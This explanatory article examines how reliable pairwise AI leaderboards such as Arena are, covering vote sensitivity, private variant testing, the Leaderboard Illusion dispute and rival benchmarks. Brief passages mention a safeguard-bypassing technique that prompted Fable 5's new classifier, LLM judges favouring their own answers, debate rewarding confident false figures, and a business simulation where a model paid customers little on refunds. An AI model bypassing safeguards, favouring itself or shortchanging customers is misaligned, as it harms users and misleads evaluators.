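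Trying every possible set of votes would take too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models. Surprising results have the most influence, for the same reason that an upset moves an online Elo rating further than an expected win. If, on a few prompts, the leader beat much stronger models than its rating would predict, removing those wins lowers its rating the most. The method then refits the ratings without the selected votes to check whether the order actually changes.

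In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the method to adding and reversing votes. The table shows how many votes they had to remove or reverse to change the top-ranked competitor in six sets of comparisons.

| Data | Comparisons | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
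| Chatbot Arena, LLM judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

Reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of removing it, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. The researchers chose the votes one by one using estimates, so a smaller set might also have worked. That may be why WebDev Arena needed so many removals.

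### Are these flips just near-ties?

Two nearly equal models will swap places after almost any small change, and this is largely what happened in the Chatbot Arena data. The 64 models had an average of about 1,800 battles each. Removing one vote moves the rating of a model with that many battles by half a point at most, so removing five could hardly have closed a gap of more than two or three points. The 95% margin of error for the gap between two such models is more than 20 points, so the confidence intervals would already have shown that the votes did not establish which model was better.

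The percentages also make the result sound more dramatic than it is. In late November 2026, Carbon led Argon by 7 points. Removing about 86 of Carbon's wins would erase that lead if its opponents were evenly matched with it. Those wins are 0.001% of the 9.2 million votes on the leaderboard, but 2% of Carbon's own votes. Most of the other votes are between other models and have little effect on which of the two is ahead.

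When there are many votes, a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of them. Suppose model A beats model B in 501,000 of a million battles. That lead is significant at the 95% level, but removing just over 2,000 of A's wins, or 0.2% of the votes, would reverse it. With only 1,000 battles, A would need 531 wins for a significant lead, and reversing it would mean removing more than 6% of the votes. A ranking is therefore not necessarily unreliable just because removing a small percentage of the votes would change it.

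Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which required the lower-ranked model to finish with its whole interval above its rival's. This took 13 times as many changes on average, as we would expect if most of the easily reversed pairs were nearly tied. At one boundary in the Chatbot Arena data, however, removing 19 votes was enough, compared with two to simply reverse the order. Removing 19 votes would move a model with 2,000 battles by less than 10 points, while its interval extends about 15 points either way. One of these models may have had few battles, or the researchers' simplified formula may have made the intervals too narrow.

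After 30 vote reversals chosen for their influence, the Kendall correlation with the original Chatbot Arena ranking fell to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. With 30 random changes, the correlation stayed close to 1, so ordinary careless votes are unlikely to change a ranking in this way.

The check is still useful because not all errors are random. Confidence intervals are calculated on the assumption that the votes are a fair sample, but a dishonest voter or a faulty filter may affect one model much more than another. The check shows how few such votes could change the result and identifies them, so that someone can read the battles and see whether the votes look reasonable. If a leader's position depends on five votes for obviously worse answers, that is a reason to investigate, regardless of the confidence interval.

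Both teams found that MT-Bench's rankings were harder to change than Chatbot Arena's. Huang and colleagues think this is probably due to MT-Bench's expert judges and carefully written prompts. But MT-Bench had only six models, some far apart in strength, and wide gaps would also make the top position harder to change. Rankings from LLM judges were not consistently more or less sensitive than those from human votes.

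The same calculations can help a leaderboard's operators choose which battles to collect next. A battle that one model should win 90% of the time gives 36% as much information about the rating gap as one between evenly matched models. In one of the datasets, adding twelve votes chosen for their effect narrowed a model's interval by 0.72% on average, compared with 0.54% for a method similar to Arena's and 0.01% for random pairs.

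### Randomness in the answers

A language model usually writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. On Arena, each battle uses newly generated answers, so this variation averages out as votes accumulate, and the confidence intervals account for it.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing some of the luck from comparisons by giving two models the same random numbers. This method, called coupled generation, adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible token's probability and chooses the token with the highest total. If both models assign the same probabilities at some point in the answer, they choose the same token. Each model on its own still produces the same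 range of answers.

Suppose two models choose between a right and a wrong answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 50%. If they draw their answers independently, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. With coupled generation, the better model is right whenever the weaker one is, and also on another 10% of attempts. The variance falls to 0.09, so the same precision takes less than a fifth as many samples.

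The savings were smaller in practice, but still large for similar models. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, comparing Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples to reach the same error. The saving reached 75% for the most similar models in the study and disappeared for very different ones.

Coupling can also change a ranking based on win rates. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, where each prompt has one good and one bad answer.

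| Model | Good answers, prompt 1 | Good answers, prompt 2 | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 3 ranks first when the models answer independently, but model 1 ranks first when they share random numbers. Both rankings use the win rates that an unlimited number of battles would produce, so the difference is not due to sampling error.

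The researchers conclude that a model's advantage in existing rankings may come partly from randomness. But the reversal in their example depends on how ties are scored. Coupling makes ties more common, and the win rates in the table give no credit for them. If each tie counts as half a win, as it usually does on a leaderboard, model 1 scores 50.4%, model 3 50.0% and model 2 49.6% with or without coupling, so their order no longer depends on the random numbers.

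The same researchers compared six versions of Llama on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using ten sets of random numbers and GPT-4o as the judge. Three of the versions were compressed copies of the 8-billion-parameter model. When the models answered independently, the uncompressed model won 38.6% of its battles and the best compressed copy won 38.3%, too close to rank them. With coupled generation, the figures were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the uncompressed model ranked clearly first. The other four versions kept the same order.

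Coupled generation is therefore most useful to a developer checking whether a small change has made a model worse. It would be hard to use on Arena, because companies would have to share their models' token probabilities with the site. The basic method also requires models to share a vocabulary, but models from different companies divide text into tokens differently. The study did not test human judges, Elo ratings or Bradley–Terry ratings.

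### GPT-4's two versions

Some differences between ratings have causes other than chance. In December 2023, the March version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that Arena thought might reflect a change in its users or the opponents each version had faced. Chiang and colleagues also reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had updated in a similar way, scored 1106 in its March version and 1112 in its June version. If a change in Arena's users had lowered the scores of later versions in general, it should have lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's June score too.

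Both versions of GPT-4 are still on the leaderboard and now have far more votes. In mid-November 2026, the March version was rated 1288 ±5 and the June version 1276 ±4. Voters did prefer the March version, but its lead had shrunk from 49 points to 12, which reduced its expected win rate from 57% to 52%. The additional votes probably corrected some error in the original gap. Style control may also have narrowed the gap, since the 2023 scores did not include it.

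### Retired models and rare pairings

When Arena retires a model, it can't collect any more votes for it, but the model's past battles against current models still help to rate those models. Arena has included such battles in its published vote totals since August 2025, though they were already part of the rating calculation before then.

Removing a single model could change the ranking considerably. Oyarhoseini and colleagues took a dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons and removed the most influential model, whose comparisons made up 6.2% of the data. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by ten places, and there were five changes to the membership of the top ten. Models that had been compared with many different models tended to affect the ranking most, because they linked models that had not been compared with each other.

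Older models have had more time to collect votes, and some pairs have been compared much more often than others. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often similar battles appear, so battles between rarely paired models count for more. This makes the ratings less dependent on which models happened to be on the site at the same time.

Giving each pairing equal weight widens the confidence interval. Suppose a model has 9,000 votes against one opponent and 1,000 against another. With equal weights, half of the result depends on only 1,000 votes. The 10,000 votes are then as informative as 3,600 evenly spread ones, and the interval widens from about ±7 points to ±11. Arena reported wider intervals and more ties between models after the change, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model.

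### Early scores

Companies can test a model on Arena anonymously before they release it. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of such a model as "preliminary" from its release until enough people have voted on the public version. The prompts and votes may change once people know a new model is available.

Early scores also tend to fall for a statistical reason. A model that enters near the top is more likely to have had good luck than bad, so its score tends to fall as votes accumulate. The table shows five models that were in the top ten soon after they joined the leaderboard in 2026.

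| Model | Early score | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1496 (start of August) | 1484 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1499 ±10 (early September) | 1493 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1504 ±11 (early September) | 1502 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1494 ±9 (early September) | 1498 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1525 (mid-October) | 1520 |

Four of the five scores fell. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash rose, and IT之家 had listed it as preliminary in September. Most of the changes were well within the early margins of error. Qwen 3.8 Max moved the furthest. It entered in fifth place, fell to 1480 and 22nd place within five weeks, and later recovered a few points. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026) listed Argon in first place in mid-October, 18 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. By late November, that lead had shrunk to 13 points.

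### Why Arena restarted Claude Fable 5's scores

Sometimes a model changes but keeps its name. Claude Fable 5 joined Arena's leaderboards on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access to it over export control concerns, according to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Later that month, Arena recalculated the model's scores on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards using only votes cast from 1 July onward.

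Arena gave no reason, but the date suggests that it was a change in Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a program that screens requests. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the safeguard-bypassing technique that had prompted the export controls. It may also block harmless requests by mistake, according to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026). A voter who received a refusal in July might have received a full answer in June, so the June votes no longer reflected the available service.

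The text leaderboard was not on Arena's list. If the classifier mainly affects requests about code and security, it may have made little difference to ordinary chat. Fable 5's text score fell 4 points to 1505 ±8 in the week of 6–12 July and was back at 1509 by early August. Changes this small could be due to chance.

### Changes of method

A new scoring rule can move every score at once. For example, Arena also publishes a version of its text leaderboard that leaves out ties. In mid-November, this raised Carbon from 1526 ±10 to 1550 ±13 and Argon from 1522 ±5 to 1547 ±7. The top eight models stayed in the same order, but Claude Opus 4.6 without extra reasoning moved from 11th to 9th.

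Carbon's 24 extra points are more than twice its margin of error, but they are not evidence about the quality of its answers. They come from the half-win rule, which pulls models' scores together. The intervals widen because fewer votes remain and because decisive votes vary more than ties.

Arena can also remove votes after counting them. Carbon's total fell from 4,273 to 4,255 in the second half of November, and the total for Claude Opus 4.6 with extra reasoning fell from 84,375 to 84,109. Filters probably removed these votes. Removing so few votes hardly affects the scores, but larger changes, such as the July 2025 reweighting or the addition of votes from ordinary chats in 2026, can affect many models at once.

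### Comparing scores from different dates

The scale itself has shifted over several years. The table shows the scores of three fixed versions of GPT-4 in December 2023 and November 2026.

| Model | December 2023 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (first version) | 1217 | 1313 | +96 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1201 | 1288 | +87 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1152 | 1276 | +124 |

None of these models became better at answering prompts. A shift in the scale moves every score by the same amount, but these three scores moved by different amounts, so the new votes or the changes of method must also have affected the models' relative scores. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score in December 2023 with 1217 points, which would not have put a model in the top 300 in November 2026.

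If a company reports that its models gained 50 points in two years, part of that gain may come from a shift in the rating scale. Readers can measure the improvement itself by comparing the older and newer models' scores on the same current leaderboard. Arena calculates these scores from all the available votes with one method, so a shift in the scale cancels out.

Arena scores from dates within a few months of each other are roughly comparable if Arena makes no major change in that time. IT之家's reports from July onward give the text scores of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with extra reasoning.

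| Week in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–12 July | 1505 ±8 | 1504 ±4 | 1 |
| 27 July–2 August | 1509 ±6 | 1505 ±4 | 4 |
| 31 August–6 September | 1507 ±5 | 1505 ±4 | 2 |
| 23–29 November | 1504 ±4 | 1503 ±3 | 1 |

Neither model's score changed by more than 5 points, and the gap between them changed by only 3. Fable 5's rank fell from first to sixth between September and November mainly because five models with higher scores joined the leaderboard or overtook it, so the last three rows are not evidence that it became worse.

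Comparisons between very old and very new models are uncertain even on a single leaderboard. In mid-November, Carbon led the first version of GPT-4 Turbo by 213 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 77%. The published intervals suggest that this gap is accurate to within about 11 points. But the two models' votes come largely from different years, with different users and prompts, and much of the comparison is indirect, through models from the years between. Arena could test the expected win rate by putting GPT-4 Turbo back on the site for a few hundred direct battles with Carbon, as it did with the March version of GPT-4 in 2023.

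## How developers can influence their own ratings

A company can raise its rating by building a better model. It can also test several versions and enter the one that scores best, train on the kinds of prompts that Arena's users send, or tune its answers to the style voters prefer. None of these methods requires votes in bad faith, and Arena's rules allow them.

### Picking the best of several variants

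Developers often end up with several candidate versions of a model, called variants. Arena lets them test these anonymously and see the scores in private. Suppose a company tests ten variants that all have a true rating of 1500, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. Some variants will score above 1500 by luck and others below. The best of the ten should score about 1508, so a company that publishes only that score gains about 8 points without improving the model.

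The expected gain is the standard error multiplied by a number that depends only on how many variants the company tests. The last column uses a standard error of 11 points, which is typical after 1,000 decisive votes.

| Variants tested | Multiplier | Gain, standard error 5 | Gain, standard error 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
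| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

This gain fades as new people vote, because luck in the early votes doesn't carry over to later ones. If a variant's first 1,000 votes put it 17 points too high, another 2,000 would reduce the error to about 6 points, even if Arena kept counting the original votes.

Real differences between variants persist. If the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best one should be about 31 points above their average. A company that finds and releases that variant has earned the higher rating in one sense, since voters do prefer it. But a rival with equally good variants that could test only one would be rated about 31 points lower on average.

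### Private tests and unpublished scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's practices favored a few large companies. They combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began investigating after a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few battles. Arena, then called LMArena, responded point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

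The researchers counted private variants by collecting about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and 10 to Google, and found none from academic labs. Another 16 on the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves, and Meta's may be unusually high because it was about to release Llama 4.

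Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that benefited select companies. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version did not make this clear. The two sides still disagree about whether smaller developers had the same opportunity in practice. The absence of academic labs from private testing doesn't settle this, because they also build fewer models.

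The size of the advantage is also disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that publishes only its best score. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. With the multipliers above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, so the simulation could not show how large the gain was on the real site.

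Arena itself estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. This is close to what luck alone would produce, since the best of 50 equally good variants should be rated 12 to 14 points too high after that many votes, depending on how many are ties. The estimate therefore seems to leave out real differences between variants. Arena considers any gain from such differences legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

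In March 2025 the researchers also ran a test on the site itself, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since two identical models with margins of about 21 points should differ by 12 points on average. But the objection still stands, because a company that can choose to publish the higher score benefits from this noise.

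Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than the 95% margin for the difference, about 34 points. This is some evidence that voters can prefer one variant of a model to another, though a single pair can't show how large the gap between variants usually is.

### Who receives the battle data

Developers who test more models also collect more data. A company that serves its own model through an API (a connection that lets other programs use it) receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Under the policy at the time, developers whose models ran on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

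Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Part of the difference came from how often Arena chose each model for a battle. Individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, while the highest share for a model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

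Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total and that the researchers' figure for open-source models, which it quoted as 8.8%, left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The figures hardly conflict, because the researchers' shares for open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%. Arena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. Singh and colleagues would instead choose the battles that most reduce uncertainty in the ratings. The two sides disagree about whether the site should put its users or its measurements first, and more data can't resolve that.

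### Training on Arena's prompts

Extra battles make a model's rating more precise but don't directly raise it. They help a company's later models if the company can learn from the prompts. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena battles. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard.

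| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. In Elo terms, the model went from 205 points behind Llama to almost level with it. Arena replied that the result is not evidence about scores on its own site, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge instead of human voters.

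The objection is partly right, because we can't tell from the experiment how many Arena points such training adds. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena, but a benchmark can rank ordinary models much as people do and still overrate a model trained on similar prompts. Still, training on the prompts people send very likely improves a model's answers to them at least a little.

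Singh and colleagues also conclude that the gains are specific to Arena, because scores on MMLU fell slightly. The drop is weak evidence, since MMLU's multiple-choice questions would probably not reveal better open-ended answers. A better test would use open-ended prompts from a different group of users. If the model improved on those too, the training would have made it more useful in general.

Learning from old prompts is easier when users repeat them. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from November 2024 to April 2025, an average of 20% each month were duplicates or near-duplicates of others from that month. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Arena later capped frequent prompts, which reduces the benefit of memorizing them, but a company can still learn which kinds of questions to expect.

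### Models that quietly disappeared

In early 2025, Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped using 205 of 243 models in battles. This was true of 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models, so open models were only somewhat more likely to be affected.

The researchers argue that retiring a model can distort the ranking, because the model keeps the results it earned on older prompts. They simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. The battles began mostly with the first task and gradually shifted to the second. When they retired D halfway through, the final order changed, because D could not gain from the shift.

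The preferences in this example are extreme, so it shows only that the problem can occur. But the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English did rise, from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A multilingual model that was retired early could have a lower rating than it would get on today's prompts.

Arena did not dispute the count of 205 in its reply. It promised to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

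### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on Arena, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Users were confused because the model did not seem better than some that ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had given Arena a slightly different version from the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". Arena responded to criticism of its dealings with Meta by saying it had helped with testing before the release, as it had for many other companies.

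Maverick's score may have been accurate for the version that voters saw, but people took it as a score for the different version they could use. More votes would not have corrected this mistake, because voters would still have been judging the first version.

Arena changed its policy in response. A company that wants a leaderboard score before its model is public must now confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena does not explain how it checks for differences, and checking may be difficult when a company runs the model on its own servers.

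### Arena's rules in late 2026

As of late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models" that are generally available worldwide. The April version required only that models be available to the public. A model qualifies if people can download it or use it through a public API or a public service such as the Gemini app. It must stay available for at least 30 days after launch.

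A company can also get a score earlier by offering the model in Arena's direct chat and publicly promising a full release within two weeks. If it misses the deadline, Arena removes the model. In April, Arena let companies choose the system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) for their public models, but the October rules no longer mention this.

Once Arena starts testing a public model, its developer cannot stop the test or keep the score private. The rules for unreleased models are much looser. The table compares Arena's full policy with what Singh and colleagues recommended in 2025.

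| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the company, which may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several variants, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
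| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions for the ranking's integrity and users' experience |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Up to 80% of battles on Arena could include an unreleased model. Every battle must include at least one public model, but only 20% have to be between two public models. Arena also shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve their models.

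The "preliminary" label partly addresses lucky scores. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to use such a label only when a company tested more than ten variants at once, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model that a company tested anonymously before release, but does not specify the number of votes. A preliminary score can still be several points too high on launch day, when it probably gets the most attention.

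New votes can't remove the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ. A company that can test 27 variants can still find the one that Arena's voters like best, and readers can't tell how many it tested. Publishing the number of variants next to each score would help, even if the other variants' scores stayed private. Readers could then be more cautious about a 10-point lead when the leading model was the best of 27 variants and its rival was the only one tested.

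### When the companies being ranked are customers

Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. In September 2025, LMArena launched a service called AI Evaluations, which gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on users' feedback, samples of the underlying data, and guaranteed delivery times. In June 2026, Arena's chief executive and co-founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualized revenue had passed $100 million. This figure projects the current rate over a full year, and Constantin notes that customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur.

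Constantin says users have submitted more than 10 million comparisons. Arena's own total is 82 million votes, so the lower figure may be the number of monthly visitors instead.

LMArena announced a $150 million funding round in January 2026 in *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, after raising $100 million in May 2025. In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

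The concern is that Arena could favor its customers. TechCrunch titled a 2026 piece *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. The research firm Sacra thinks that much of the early revenue came from a few large customers, including leading AI developers. If so, losing one could be costly. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, Sacra adds that even the appearance of bias could damage the business, because customers will pay for evaluations only if they believe nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard.

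Arena says that payment does not affect the ranking. When it became a company in April 2025, it promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. When it launched the paid service, LMArena committed to evaluating all models by the same method, with no preferential treatment, and offered flexible pricing to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models.

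Singh and colleagues did not find that Arena had changed a score for a customer, and their study predates the paid service. But outsiders don't have Arena's full data, so they can't rule out favoritism in how it chooses battles or filters votes.

A conflict of interest could also affect Arena's rules without anyone altering a score. Sacra reports that customers pay more as they use more battles, votes and prompts, so Arena earns more when companies test more. A limit on private variants would probably reduce that income, and a duty to publish every score might discourage companies from testing early versions. Arena therefore has a financial reason to keep private testing as unrestricted as it is now, even if it also believes that this testing improves models.

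## How other pairwise leaderboards differ

Tuning a model to please Arena's voters may not help it on a leaderboard that uses different prompts or judges. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use fixed prompts and an LLM judge. SciArena asks researchers to vote on answers about scientific papers. GDPval-AA, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compares finished work such as reports and spreadsheets. Arena also has separate leaderboards for web search and code.

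| Leaderboard | Prompts | What wins | Judge | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Users' own | The answer the voter prefers | The prompt's author | Bradley–Terry with style control |
| Arena, search | Users' own, for models that search the web | The answer the voter prefers | The prompt's author | Bradley–Terry with corrections for voting biases |
| Arena, code | Users' own requests for websites and apps | The website or app the voter prefers | The prompt's author | Bradley–Terry |
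| AlpacaEval | 805 fixed instructions | An answer better than the baseline model's | LLM | Win rate, corrected for length |
| Arena-Hard | 750 fixed prompts | An answer better than the baseline model's | LLM | Win rate |
| SciArena | Researchers' questions about published papers | The answer the researcher prefers | Researchers | Bradley–Terry |
| GDPval-AA | Fixed tasks from 44 occupations | The better piece of work | LLM | Elo-style score |

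### Fixed prompts and one opponent

AlpacaEval takes its instructions from five older test sets. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 500 difficult questions, mostly on software, math and logic, and 250 creative writing prompts, all from Arena's users. Both benchmarks were still in use in 2026, when Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested baseline models on them.

A developer can run either test without waiting for voters and repeat it after every change to a model. All models answer the same prompts and are compared with the same baseline, so the scores are easy to compare. But the ranking depends on the judge's preferences and the choice of baseline. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Developers can also train on the prompts, which are public.

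Arena-Hard's judge rates the better answer as slightly or clearly better, but a plain win rate counts both as wins. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that, with an average baseline, using these margins would cut the number of prompts needed to detect a small advantage from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than Arena-Hard has.

### Expert voters

The Allen Institute for AI launched SciArena in July 2025 with researchers from Yale and New York University. A researcher asks a question about the scientific literature, and two anonymous models write answers that cite published papers. The researcher then votes for one of the answers.

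Specialists are more likely than ordinary voters to notice when a cited paper does not support a claim. This matters because overlooked errors explained much of the disagreement between Arena's voters and the graduate students who checked their votes.

Experts have little time to vote, which limits how much data these leaderboards can collect. SciArena started with about 13,000 votes on 23 models, or roughly 1,130 battles per model. With that many battles, each rating has a margin of error of about ±20 points, even if every vote has a winner. The results also cover only one kind of task, so the best model for summarizing malaria research may not be the best for writing a speech.

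### Finished work

GDPval-AA uses tasks from OpenAI's GDPval, a set based on real jobs in 44 occupations. Each model can use a command line and the web, and works until it has produced its files. An LLM judge then compares two models' files without knowing which models made them.

These tasks are closer to paid work than most chat prompts. They are also harder to judge, since a spreadsheet can look professional and still contain a wrong formula.

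On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GDPval-AA from its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* still lists version 2.1 of the test among its additional evaluations. The company may have removed the test partly because the GDPval tasks are public, while 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers.

### Search and code on Arena

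Arena was still adding models to its search and code leaderboards in October 2026, including eight search models in one day. Voters judge a search answer on both what the model found and how well it explained it, so a model that finds better sources can lose to one that writes better.

On Code Arena, users ask for a website or an app and try both results. They can see whether a button works, so their votes are better evidence than votes on code they have only read. But a user who tries an online shop for two minutes probably won't notice that its customer records are unprotected.

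LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes a process that scores each model on three aspects and gives every prompt, model version and vote a traceable ID. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for complete applications, because developers also need working databases and user logins.

Some entries on Code Arena combine a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has an entry with OpenAI's Codex harness. The rating applies to the combination, so the same model could score differently with another harness. In September, Arena compared 21 combinations of models and harnesses and found that the harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

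### Games with a fixed rule

Leaderboards based on games can use rules instead of a judge to decide who wins. When two language models play chess, a program checks the moves and determines the result, so neither model can win by writing more attractively. Kaggle's Game Arena opened with such matches in August 2025. Chess measures planning and the ability to keep track of a position, but a model that plays chess well may still be poor at other tasks, such as writing cover letters.

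A win rule also misses differences between models that it does not score. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, runs a contest in which models manage competing simulated businesses and the one with the most money wins. (Several models compete at once, so it is not strictly pairwise.) According to Arcalea's *Your AI Will Cheat on Its Own Test*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus tied for first over six runs. GPT-5.6 Sol approved about 71% of refund requests and paid customers $655, while Opus approved about 10% and paid $8.54. The contest measures only the ability to make money, so a company choosing a model for customer service would need other information too.

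### Debates between models

A debate still needs a judge, but it tests whether a model can answer an opponent's arguments. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2025), Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban had nine models debate 25 topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Each debate had four rounds, and GPT-4 was the judge. Every pair debated each topic twice, swapping sides, and a model had to win both debates to win the topic.

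This strict rule produces many draws. Llama-2-70B won one topic against GPT-3.5, lost two and drew 22. Speaking order or the side argued may have decided many of those debates.

GPT-4 was also a competitor, and against the other eight models it won 165 topics, drew 34 and lost one. Moniri and colleagues argue that the judge can't bias the game because both models play both roles. Swapping roles removes an advantage for the first speaker, but not a judge's preference for its own style. Self-preference probably doesn't explain GPT-4's record, though, since it beat Llama-2-13B by 22 topics to 0 with itself as judge and by 21 to 0 with Llama-3-70B as judge.

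Three student volunteers each judged 50 debates between two Llama models and agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time. Clarity and coherence were the most common reasons in GPT-4's judgments. The format therefore measures how well a model can argue and persuade, and a model that states false figures confidently might do well. Moniri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that human voters on Chatbot Arena may also reward answers that merely sound factual.

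### Why Arena rates agents without battles

Arena opened its agent leaderboard, Agent Arena, on 4 June 2026. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search and a command line. In one week before the launch, users gave Arena's agents 160,480 tasks, and the average session included about 16 tool calls.

Pairwise voting would be awkward here because two agents would have to do each task and the user would have to check both results. In November, the median coding task took Claude Fable 5.2 an hour and cost $33. Users also correct an agent as it works, sometimes over hundreds of turns. Two agents would soon need different corrections, so they would no longer be doing the same task.

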